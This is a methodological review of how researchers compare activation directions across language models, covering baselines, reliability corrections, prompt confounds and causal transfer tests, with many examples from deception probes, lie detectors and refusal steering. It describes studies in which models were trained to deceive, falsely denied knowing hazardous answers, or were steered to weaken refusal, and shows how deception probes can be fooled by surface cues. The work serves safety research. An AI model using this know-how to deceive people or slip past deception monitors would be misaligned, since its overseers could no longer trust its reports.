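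Real but unrelated directions are a better baseline than artificial ones, and a study of brain recordings illustrates why. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, used recordings from 121 people listening to a story to reconstruct features of the speech, such as its loudness over time, and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. Shuffling the time points of the real feature gave a null distribution that was far too narrow, because it destroyed the slow rhythm that makes any two stretches of speech somewhat alike. Geirnaert and colleagues instead recommend comparing the reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story. Isotropic directions have the same defect as the shuffled speech, because they lack the structure shared by all directions estimated from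 real prompts.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) transfers directions between model families to counteract misbehaviour that spreads after narrow fine-tuning. It counts an effect as specific only if every control achieves less than half of it. There are three controls: a random direction, a direction perpendicular to the tested one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. The second adds little to the first, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is already almost perpendicular to the tested one. The third is more demanding because it comes from the same estimation procedure as the tested direction.

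Some similarity between models may not come from training. Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, and even an untrained network gives different words different activations. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison in copies of the models with random weights.

The result of this check depends on how much of the trained model the randomised copy keeps. Murphy and Brostow randomised the layers of ten language models but kept the trained vectors that turn the final activation into words. CKA between the models' single-word directions was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the fully trained models. Random layers preserve much of the geometry of the word vectors because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of only 0.01 to 0.06 between trained image classifiers and completely untrained ones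 of the same design.

### A "universal" safety vector with a cosine of 0.72

An undated research note, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, shows why these baselines matter. It estimated a direction in each of seven models as the difference in means between 300 unsafe and 300 safe prompts. The models were split into a group of three small Pythia models and a group of four larger chat models (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Within each group, ridge regression on 3,000 harmless instructions mapped the directions into the space of a reference model. A singular value decomposition of the mapped directions gave the group's "universal" vector, the direction that best summarises them. Its cosine with the individual models' directions averaged about 0.72.

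Fitting the map on harmless text without safety labels was good practice, but the note doesn't report what cosine to expect by chance. It includes no comparison with random or shuffled directions, a map fitted on mismatched prompts, unrelated concepts or untrained models.

The minimum for this cosine is also far above zero, because the universal vector summarizes the same directions that the note compares it with. For k directions of length one, the squared cosines with their best summary average at least 1/k, even if the directions are perpendicular to each other. The root mean square cosine is therefore at least 0.58 in the group of three and 0.50 in the group of four. If all pairs of models in a group were equally similar, an average of 0.72 would require a cosine of only 0.28 between any two of the three Pythia models, or 0.36 between any two of the four chat models.

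Researchers can avoid this problem by building the summary from all models but one and comparing it with the model left out. With the pairwise cosines just given, this comparison would give about 0.35 for the Pythia models and 0.47 for the chat models. A null that repeats the whole procedure, including the decomposition, would also account for the problem.

The cosines that the note reports between the carried directions and the reference model's own direction are somewhat better evidence. They were positive and mostly above 0.5, and the decomposition cannot inflate them. But ridge regression tends to preserve the dominant, most predictable directions of the target space and shrink the others, so it may push the directions of any two concepts closer together. Measuring how much of the similarity this explains would require carrying unrelated concepts through the same map.

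In the reading test, the universal vector separated safe from unsafe activations better than the native direction in two models, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.74 in Pythia-410M and from 0.68 to 0.79 in Mistral. It did worse in the other five. In Llama-2-13B, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.23, so the vector usually ranked unsafe prompts as safer than safe ones, even though the note describes that model's cosine as high. These results suggest that the directions may be related, but they don't show that the seven models share a safety direction.

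### How high could the cosine be?

Even a perfect match would not produce a cosine of 1, because researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts. An estimate consists of the true direction, with some length s, plus a random error of length e. In a space with many dimensions, the errors of two independent estimates are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. The cosine between the two estimates is then about

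r = s² / (s² + e²),

which is the reliability of the estimate. Each estimate has a cosine of √r with the true direction. If the true directions of two models have a cosine of c after mapping, the cosine to expect between their estimates is

observed cosine ≈ c √(r_A r_B).

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the ceiling is √0.4, or about 0.63. An observed cosine of 0.4 then implies a true cosine of 0.4/0.63, which is also about 0.63. Noise therefore explains part of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect match, but not all of it. Psychologists have used this correction since Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904.

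To measure a direction's reliability, researchers randomly split the prompts in half, estimate the direction from each half, and compute the cosine between the two estimates. They repeat this for many splits and average the cosines. Because each estimate uses only half the prompts, this average, r, understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. For example, if the average cosine is 0.67, the full estimate has a reliability of 0.8.

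The ceiling is just as useful when researchers find no match. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant context changes eight language models' answers to the same questions, and found near-zero correlations between models. On one benchmark, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, and noise cannot explain the absence of a relationship.

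For refusal, the ceiling is usually close to 1. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows that the expected cosine between the two halves is 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d. Here n is the number of prompts in each group, d is the width of the activations, and ρ is the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, ρ reached 61, and the cosine between the halves ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers. If two models both had cosines this high between their halves, noise could not reduce a strong match between their refusal directions to a cosine of 0.3.

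When a direction is this reliable, even a cosine very close to 1 needs a reference value. Varshney discusses a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantization. Earlier researchers took this as evidence that the direction survived, but they did not report how many prompts they used. Extrapolating from Qwen, Varshney estimates that directions computed from two halves of the data in the original model would have a cosine between 0.958 (with 100 prompts per group) and 0.998 (with 1,024). Without the prompt count, we cannot tell whether 0.996 is a perfect match or a small but real change.

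Varshney then ran the comparison in Qwen with 89 prompts per group. With weights stored in 4 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965. Directions estimated from two halves of the data in the 4-bit model agreed at 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random splits, so the direction had moved. This check was needed because quantization could also have lowered the cosine by making the estimate noisier, without moving the direction.

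Other directions are much less reliable. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions in four models from two halves of the data, each with about 30 pairs of messages. The directions from the two halves agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. A probe could still predict sentiment in Yoruba above chance, with 62.5% accuracy in one Gemma model where the halves agreed at only 0.10. Good classification therefore doesn't show that the direction is well determined. They also found that the difference in means was more reproducible than a probe's weights in all 23 cases they compared, which makes it the better choice for comparing models.

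### When the ceiling misleads

The correction assumes that the errors in the two models are independent. If researchers use the same prompts in both, a few unusual prompts may push both estimates the same way, and the observed cosine can exceed the ceiling. This happened when Varshney stored Qwen's weights in 8 bits. The 8-bit model's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, but directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts within the 8-bit model had a cosine of only 0.983. It also happened in all 15 of Said and colleagues' comparisons between original texts and versions translated into English and back. A simple solution is to estimate model A's direction from one half of the prompts and model B's from the other.

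The halves should also share nothing that could make them agree for the wrong reason. Said and colleagues kept all messages about a topic in the same half, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which studies medical risk assessments, divides its data by patient. But even a careful division measures reliability for only one style of prompt. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven styles of prompt for the same behaviours in Llama-2-7B. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Researchers who use different styles in two models should therefore expect a cosine below the ceiling measured within either style.

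Errors in the alignment map also lower the observed cosine, and splitting the prompts does not correct for them. A corrected cosine of 0.63 could mean that the models' directions differ, or that they coincide and the map is inaccurate. Researchers can measure part of this error by fitting the map twice on separate texts, applying both versions to the same direction, and comparing the results.

A match can identify a particular concept only if the ceiling, meaning the cosine between two estimates of that concept's direction, is well above the cosine between that concept and others. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated directions for emotions in a speech model twice, from five speakers and then from five others. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60, a gap of 0.05. For "sad", the gap was 0.58. If a direction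 from another model matched "angry" at 0.60, that would be close to the ceiling, but it would be equally good evidence for "surprise".

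## Could the match come from the prompts rather than the behaviour?

Researchers who compare directions between models usually give every model the same two sets of prompts. If the sets differ in length, template or tone as well as in the behaviour, each model's direction will include both kinds of difference, and the directions may match only because of the surface difference.

Suppose an alignment map has brought two models into a common space, and the deceptive prompts are longer than the honest ones. In each model, the difference in means has a component of 3 along a shared length direction and a component of 1 along the model's own deception direction. If the two deception directions are perpendicular to each other and to length, the differences in means are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 9/10, even though the models share nothing related to deception.

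A permutation test will not detect that the match comes from prompt length. Shuffling the labels "honest" and "deceptive" breaks their link with length as well as with deception, so the shuffled directions match poorly and the real match of 0.9 looks highly significant. Splitting the prompts to estimate the ceiling doesn't help either, because both halves contain the same difference in length.

### Labels that never disagree

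In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every example used to fit a probe, so the data cannot determine which label the probe measures. The experiments use a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be tracking either.

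Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival in every test. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

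In Llama-3.1-8B, two truth probes fitted under different system prompts both perfectly classified new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. This matters for comparisons between models because two probes can agree completely on one kind of prompt and give opposite answers on another. Testing more prompts of the first kind, or more models on those prompts, would not reveal the disagreement.

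### Deception or prompt format?

*Rift* is a good test case because it reports both a strong match between models, which it calls a "universal deception geometry", and a control that complicates that match. The single-author study, from June 2026, compared three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. It collected honest and deceptive activations for 24 facts and described each activation by its cosines with 48 neutral anchor prompts. It then tested whether a probe trained on these relative representations in one model could detect deception in another. The AUROC for the six transfers ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933, and each was significant in a test with 5,000 shuffles.

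Those shuffles treat the 24 facts as independent examples of deception. But all the lies came from one role-play template, so they give only one independent example of a deceptive format. *Rift* therefore added a second format, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. When both the format and the model family changed, the mean AUROC was still 0.821. Of the 18 transfers between formats, 16 or 17 were significant (the paper gives both counts). The probe evidently doesn't depend on the exact wording of the role-play. However, both formats set up a game and ask for a falsehood, so a probe that detected such instructions would also transfer between them.

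The deceptive prompts were also longer. In a related test across languages, they averaged 73 tokens and the honest prompts 43. After the study padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equalise the lengths, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or inverted, with the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly 0.

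One explanation is a confound, in which the original probe may have relied on length or other format features, and Phi-3 had no shared deception signal to keep the ranking correct once those features changed. The other is a padding artefact, in which the models do share a deception signal but the filler disturbs Phi-3 enough to hide it. There is some evidence for an artefact, since with padding the distance between honest and deceptive activations, measured in anchor coordinates, was 0.35 in Phi-3 and only about 0.10 in the other two models.

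The inversion also suggests that the filler had an effect of its own. If length had been the only cue, equalizing it would have brought the AUROC close to 0.5. A score near 0 means that something still separated the two groups, but in the opposite direction. This doesn't support the claim about Phi-3, because the study doesn't show that a shared deception signal remains apart from the filler's effect. The transfer that remained between Qwen and SmolLM2 is also inconclusive, since the padded honest prompts and the deceptive prompts still differed in wording.

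*Rift* leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved until someone runs an "answer-span-based control", which would presumably compare activations over the answer rather than at the end of the prompt. That would reduce the filler's influence but not eliminate it, because activations in the answer depend on all the preceding text. A cleaner test would put honest and deceptive instructions in the same game format, each with and without filler. If the filler is the problem, deceptive prompts should score higher than honest ones with the same amount of filler. If the original match came from the format, the two should score the same even without filler.

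### Harm or grammar?

An informal analysis posted on a forum suggests that models can agree on a direction that doesn't track its intended property. Its author wrote 20 pairs of requests in the imperative, such as one for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a candle. In each of six models, the first principal component of the differences within pairs served as a "content" direction. The models' rankings along this direction agreed closely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89. The author then measured how strongly a sentence's score depended on its harmfulness and on its grammatical register (command or statement). On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of register was 0.61 and the effect of harm was 0.006.

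The author concludes that harm may not be linearly encoded at all, but the design doesn't support this. Commands and statements probably differ along many directions, so even a random direction might show a large effect of register, and the author reports no comparison with random directions. Principal component analysis also usually subtracts the average first, which here would remove the harm direction itself, the part that the 20 harmful-minus-harmless differences share. The author doesn't report whether the average was subtracted. But a direction containing the average difference should at least separate the pairs used to compute it, and this one barely distinguished harmful from harmless sentences, even though half of the test sentences appear to come from those pairs.

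Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mood Matters*. They trained a harm probe only on imperative requests and tested it on held-out requests in eight grammatical forms. Its accuracy stayed at about 70% in all of them, so the probe was not detecting grammar alone. But refusal depended on grammatical form in all 16 models they tested. A direction estimated from what a model refuses could therefore contain a grammatical component even if the model represents harm independently of grammar.

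### The dataset determines which direction is compared

Even a dataset without an obvious surface cue may identify only one of several real directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains truth directions ranging from ones that work for every kind of truth to ones that work for only one. They trained separate probes in Llama-3.3-70B on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The probes did equally badly when the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the request.

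A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general direction. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if each kind of statement varied only along its own direction, and these directions were all perpendicular, their sum would still classify every kind correctly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this sort. Their evidence for specific directions is more convincing, because after removing the general ones, they found further directions that each classified one kind of statement accurately and the others at close to chance.

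Testing a jointly trained probe on kinds of data it has never seen is a stricter test of generality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, mainly with Llama-2-7B-chat. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on tasks absent from its training. This suggests that the datasets share only part of the truth signal.

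If a researcher estimates one model's truth direction from factual statements and another's from sycophantic lies, the directions may barely match even if the models are identical. Using the same narrow dataset for both models can produce the opposite error, a match that holds only for that dataset.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured how much the method of eliciting lies affects the deception direction within one model, Llama-3.1-70B. One direction came from lies the model was instructed to tell, and the other from lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. Averaged over the response at layer 35, the cosine between them was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. Projecting out the direction that separated the two settings raised the cosine, so part of the mismatch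 came from the setting rather than the deception. If researchers elicit lies differently in two models, a cosine of 0.5 between the models' deception directions may therefore be as high as the match within a single model.

The choice of cosine matters too. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between truth probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even when a probe transferred almost perfectly. They compared it with a version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

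weighted cosine = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes. The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data well, another whose scores correlate with it should do so too. The weighted cosine is therefore a good measure of whether two probes agree on a given dataset, but it can change when the dataset does.

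Whole-space scores also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The similarity between two models often changed from one dataset to another, especially for pairs with moderate scores. The pattern of similarities was more stable across datasets among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than among image classifiers.

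### Matching the wording

The simplest remedy is to compare responses that have the same wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a benchmark in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most honest replies were not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

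Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They tested three directions derived mainly from the difference between deceptive and honest role-play characters. All three scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range for random directions, which extended to 0.733. The three directions also failed to beat random ones on Qwen2.5-72B and were borderline on Gemma-3-27B, but one did beat random ones on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

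Better results came from a direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. When the replies were identical, this direction scored clearly above the random range on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840) and narrowly above it on Qwen. It did not score above the range on Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies. Identical replies do not remove every confound, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. Differences in topic may be why some random directions scored as high as 0.73.

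### Crossing the conditions

In a crossed design, each version of the behaviour appears with each version of the surface feature. To separate deception from length, researchers need honest and deceptive prompts of both lengths. They compute the difference in means separately for short and long prompts, then average the two results. This cancels the length components in the example at the start of this section, leaving (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0. Comparing the short-prompt and long-prompt directions also shows whether the deception direction changes with length.

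von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed how much such controls can change a result. They asked models factual questions, either as a normal assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the original data, the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false, and most of the earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. They then placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt. A probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

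In another test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. One probe, built from instructions to be honest or untruthful, scored 0.07 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.00 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.03 on Gemma 4 31B. The scores were similar across the three models, apparently because the probe measured whether the answer followed instructions rather than whether it was true. A researcher who had tested only prompts where the true answer also followed the instructions could have mistaken the probe's direction for a universal truth direction.

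To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the behaviour, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer. The resulting probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models, with or without a shared prompt. Its near-perfect scores on the formatting test are less informative, because the researchers had designed the training data to remove that confound. Their three tests for specific confounds also don't cover every confound. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three with at least 0.99, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character prompt.

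Researchers should also elicit the behaviour in several formats. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes, while training data explained 2.5%. The paper attributes this to probes detecting the intent to deceive, which the system prompt sets. But probes that detected the wording of the instruction would produce the same result. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can express the same intent in different words, train a probe on each format and test it on all the others. They should report the weakest results as well as the average, since a probe that relies on wording may fail on only a few combinations of formats.

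### Correcting for the inputs and testing elsewhere

If the prompts already exist, a statistical correction can remove some surface similarity. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start with a table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs. For each model's own similarity table K, they find the multiple α of K₀ that fits K best by least squares, and subtract it:

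K_corrected = K − αK₀.

The next step is to compute CKA or RSA from the corrected tables. In one example with image networks, CKA was 0.99 between two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise, but only 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. The correction lowered the score to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair, so the related networks now scored as more similar. The correction helped mainly in early layers. In the later blocks, neither version of CKA reliably distinguished related networks from scrambled ones.

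Researchers can make a similar correction for a single direction by regressing each model's scores on the length, template and grammatical form of the prompts, then correlating what is left across models. This works only if those features vary among both honest and deceptive prompts. If every deceptive prompt uses one template and every honest prompt another, no regression can separate the effect of deception from that of the template. The correction also removes only the effects of features that researchers thought to measure.

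The final test should use datasets that played no part in finding the direction, preferably ones in which the suspected cue is absent or reversed. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on entirely honest text that superficially resembled deception. They warn that such probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas, role-play or negative sentiment rather than to deception itself. Running the same test on a transferred probe and the target model's native probe would show whether they produce the same false positives.

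## Does the direction do the same work in each model?

Even when two models' directions match and the prompts cannot explain the match, it shows only that both models contain similar directions, not that both use them. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ along (0.6, 0.8) in models A and B. In A, which has had safety training, later layers compute a refusal score equal to the activation's component along that direction. In B, which has not, the refusal score equals the component along (0.8, −0.6). The difference in means is the same in both models, so only an intervention can reveal that A uses this direction for refusal and B does not. Adding five times the direction to an activation raises A's refusal score by 5 and leaves B's unchanged.

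Real models show similar gaps. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes with directions trained to change a model's output under intervention. For a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B, the direction of a probe fitted without a penalty on large weights was 84.7 degrees away from the direction that changed the output. A ridge probe, which adds that penalty, was 26.3 degrees away when the penalty's strength was chosen by testing interventions. Unpenalised probes from two models could therefore match even if neither model uses the directions they find.

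*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and found mismatches between their alignment and their effects. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one dataset had the intended effect on other datasets even though it was not aligned with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect.

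### The recovered fraction

In a causal test, researchers carry a direction from a source model into a target model, add or remove it while the target runs, and measure the target's behaviour. They then repeat the measurement with the target's native direction, with control directions of equal strength, and with no intervention. The recovered fraction is

(transferred − control) / (native − control).

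The recovered fraction is 0 if the transferred direction does no better than the control and 1 if it does as well as the native one. When Cheng and colleagues swapped facts between models in *Plato's Key*, the median success rate was 41% for transferred activations and 55% for the recipient's own, and the highest control result in any pair was 2.2%. The recovered fraction is therefore (41 − 2.2) / (55 − 2.2), or about 0.73. This estimate is slightly low because it uses the highest control result. With a control of zero, the fraction would be 0.75.

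The formula subtracts the control rather than the result without intervention because random directions often have some effect. In the STEERCHECK experiment, for example, a random direction would seem to recover a quarter of the effect if measured against the unsteered model.

The choice of control changes the conclusion of *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. The paper fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers that did not call for it. It then used ridge regression to map each model's misalignment direction into the others. On 115 prompts, subtracting Qwen's direction in Llama reduced the number of such answers by 46, and subtracting Llama's own direction reduced it by 51, so the transfer seems to recover 90% of the effect.

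But in all six transfers that worked, a random direction of the same size achieved at least half of the reduction. Random directions matched to the size of Llama's own vector changed the count by no more than 2. Subtracting the matching control from each effect leaves at most 23 answers for the transferred direction and at least 49 for the native one, a ratio below 0.5. The difference between the two controls also suggests that the transferred vectors disturbed the models much more than the native ones did. Rescaling both to the same strength would have made the comparison fairer.

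The fraction is unreliable when the native direction barely works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) steered five models with directions from one another and reported success rates of 71.0% for transferred directions, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The recovered fraction would be 5.3/2.3, or 2.3. But the native effect in the denominator is only 2.3 percentage points, and the advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the fraction doesn't show that transferred directions are more than twice as good. Researchers should report the underlying rates alongside the fraction, and compute it only for targets in which the native direction clearly works.

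### Baselines and outcome measures

A high compliance rate after an intervention can look like successful transfer even when the intervention did not raise compliance. In Ivanova's study of low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 87.9% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik before any intervention. After Ivanova removed the direction estimated from Bashkir, compliance fell to 72.2% and 84.6%. On her scale, which divides the change by the largest increase possible, the effects were −1.30 and −0.91. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik at 92.0%, an effect of zero.

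Neither direction weakened refusal in its own language, so there was no effect to transfer. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes the same problem for probes. It trained a probe in each of 17 languages and tested it on the other 16. Transfer accuracy fell as the languages became less similar (correlation −0.66). But four probes were at or below chance in their own language, and the probes were generally less accurate in languages that differ most from the rest. Part of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore come from probes that did not work even in their own language.

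Correcting for the baseline can magnify the uncertainty. In Tajik, compliance could rise by only 8 points, so a sampling error of 2 points becomes an error of 0.25 on Ivanova's scale. Ivanova reports an effect of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, but this is too small to distinguish from zero because the 95% interval for compliance after the intervention (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the original 87.9%.

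Adding the English direction, the opposite intervention, has more room to show an effect in these languages because compliance starts high. It lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. However, Ivanova tested only one model and didn't add random directions for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much of each drop any change of the same size would have caused.

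How researchers score the behaviour also matters. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) criticises studies of steering transfer for relying on coarse measures, such as whether a response contains a refusal phrase. Such measures can miss what the model does. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools. These models sometimes refuse a request in words while proposing the harmful call, so they counted any response that included such a call as a violation, whatever the text said.

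### What had the map already seen?

A map fitted on the prompts that define a direction can carry the source's difference in means onto the target's by construction. Testing behaviour does not solve this problem, because if the map simply produces the target's own direction, the intervention will work but show only that the target's own direction works. How much a transfer study reveals therefore depends greatly on the data used to fit the map.

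Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that cause unwanted behaviour). The transferred vectors changed the target models' outputs as expected, and smaller models could be used to steer larger ones. However, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, note that the maps used for the transfer were trained on each task's own data. Bello and colleagues add that most of these maps were nonlinear autoencoders and that the results for affine maps were mixed or negative. The 2025 study is good evidence that interventions can be reused, but weaker evidence that the models shared these directions before the maps were trained.

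Bello and colleagues avoided this problem in their transfers between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by fitting their maps on general text and ordinary chat data. They compared the transferred refusal vector with the native one and with no steering, but not with control directions. For other behaviours, they used multiple-choice questions to measure how strongly Gemma-2-9B preferred one answer over another. Across questions, its preferences under the transferred vector correlated highly with those under the native vector.

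This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the same model answered the same questions in both conditions, and its preferences differ between questions even without steering. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1. Correlating the changes that the two vectors cause would be a better test.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained the maps to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, not to reproduce a particular behaviour. They then estimated vectors that make Gemma-2-2B respond in a given language, using 100 pairs of translated texts for each, and transferred the vectors to Gemma-2-9B.

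Chen and colleagues compared their results with those from native steering and from no steering. Transfer was nearly complete for some languages and almost absent for others, so an average recovered fraction would describe few of them well. A random direction is very unlikely to make a model answer in a particular language, such as Portuguese, so the random-direction control can be assumed to be near zero here. The same can't be assumed for refusal or for code disappearing from answers, because a general disturbance may also cause these.

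Huang and colleagues report that vectors from smaller models can steer larger ones. Their linear maps also worked for concepts other than those used to fit them. Control directions are still needed to show that the effect is specific to the concept.

Armstrong and colleagues varied the map's training data. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs of models. They transferred a refusal direction and a correctness direction that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of the native effect that each map recovered, where 0% is the result without the direction.

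| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal of harmless prompts | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Correct answers, ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 77 | 16 |
| The same, plus prompts from the tested task | 102 | 98 | 88 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 82 | 73 |
| Mathematics problems only | 2 | 15 | −66 |
| Ordinary questions, but with a random source direction | 0 | −3 | −149 |

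Armstrong and colleagues interpret the 102% as evidence that the models share a refusal mechanism. The 54% is better evidence, because the map that reached 102% was fitted on the task prompts for refusal, which were half harmful and half harmless. The map received no labels, but the gap between the two groups is so large that a map fitted on them would reproduce it even if each harmful prompt in one model were paired with a different harmful prompt in the other. Just 16 prompts of each kind were enough to reach 102%, which fits this explanation.

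Researchers could settle this by shuffling the pairs within each group, refitting the map and testing it again. If recovery stayed near 100%, the task prompts would just be supplying the target's own direction. The random source directions don't rule this out, because Armstrong and colleagues passed them only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a rotation because they had the same concern about ridge maps.

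At the strength used for the comparison, the native direction made five of the ten target models refuse 92% to 100% of harmless prompts. Since this is close to the maximum, a somewhat weaker transferred direction could have looked just as good in these models. This seems to have made little difference, because recovery with the task prompts was still 95% over the full range of strengths.

The result for ordinary questions avoids both problems. The map's training data contained no deliberate contrast between harmful and harmless requests, recovery was well below its maximum, and random directions recovered at most 1%. The 95% interval, 37% to 70%, accounts for models being shared among the 100 pairs in this test. This is good evidence that part of a refusal direction's function carries over between model families.

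*PRISM* uses a similarly strict test. Bonás and colleagues fitted their maps only on harmless tool requests, dropped the maps' constant term when transferring a direction, and compared the result with the larger model's native direction. They report successful transfer for harmful tool calls from Qwen3.5-9B to the 27B model, from Ministral-3-8B to 14B, and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. Both models in each pair come from the same family, so the result is evidence of transfer across model sizes more than across architectures.

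### When a failed transfer is informative

A neutral map can also fail because its training data barely vary along the direction. A ridge penalty λ keeps a share s²/(s² + λ) of any component along a principal axis of the data, where s² is the sum of the data's squared deviations along that axis. The share is 90% if s² is nine times λ. If the data do not vary along the axis, the share is zero, and the map loses a direction that lies on that axis even if the models share it.

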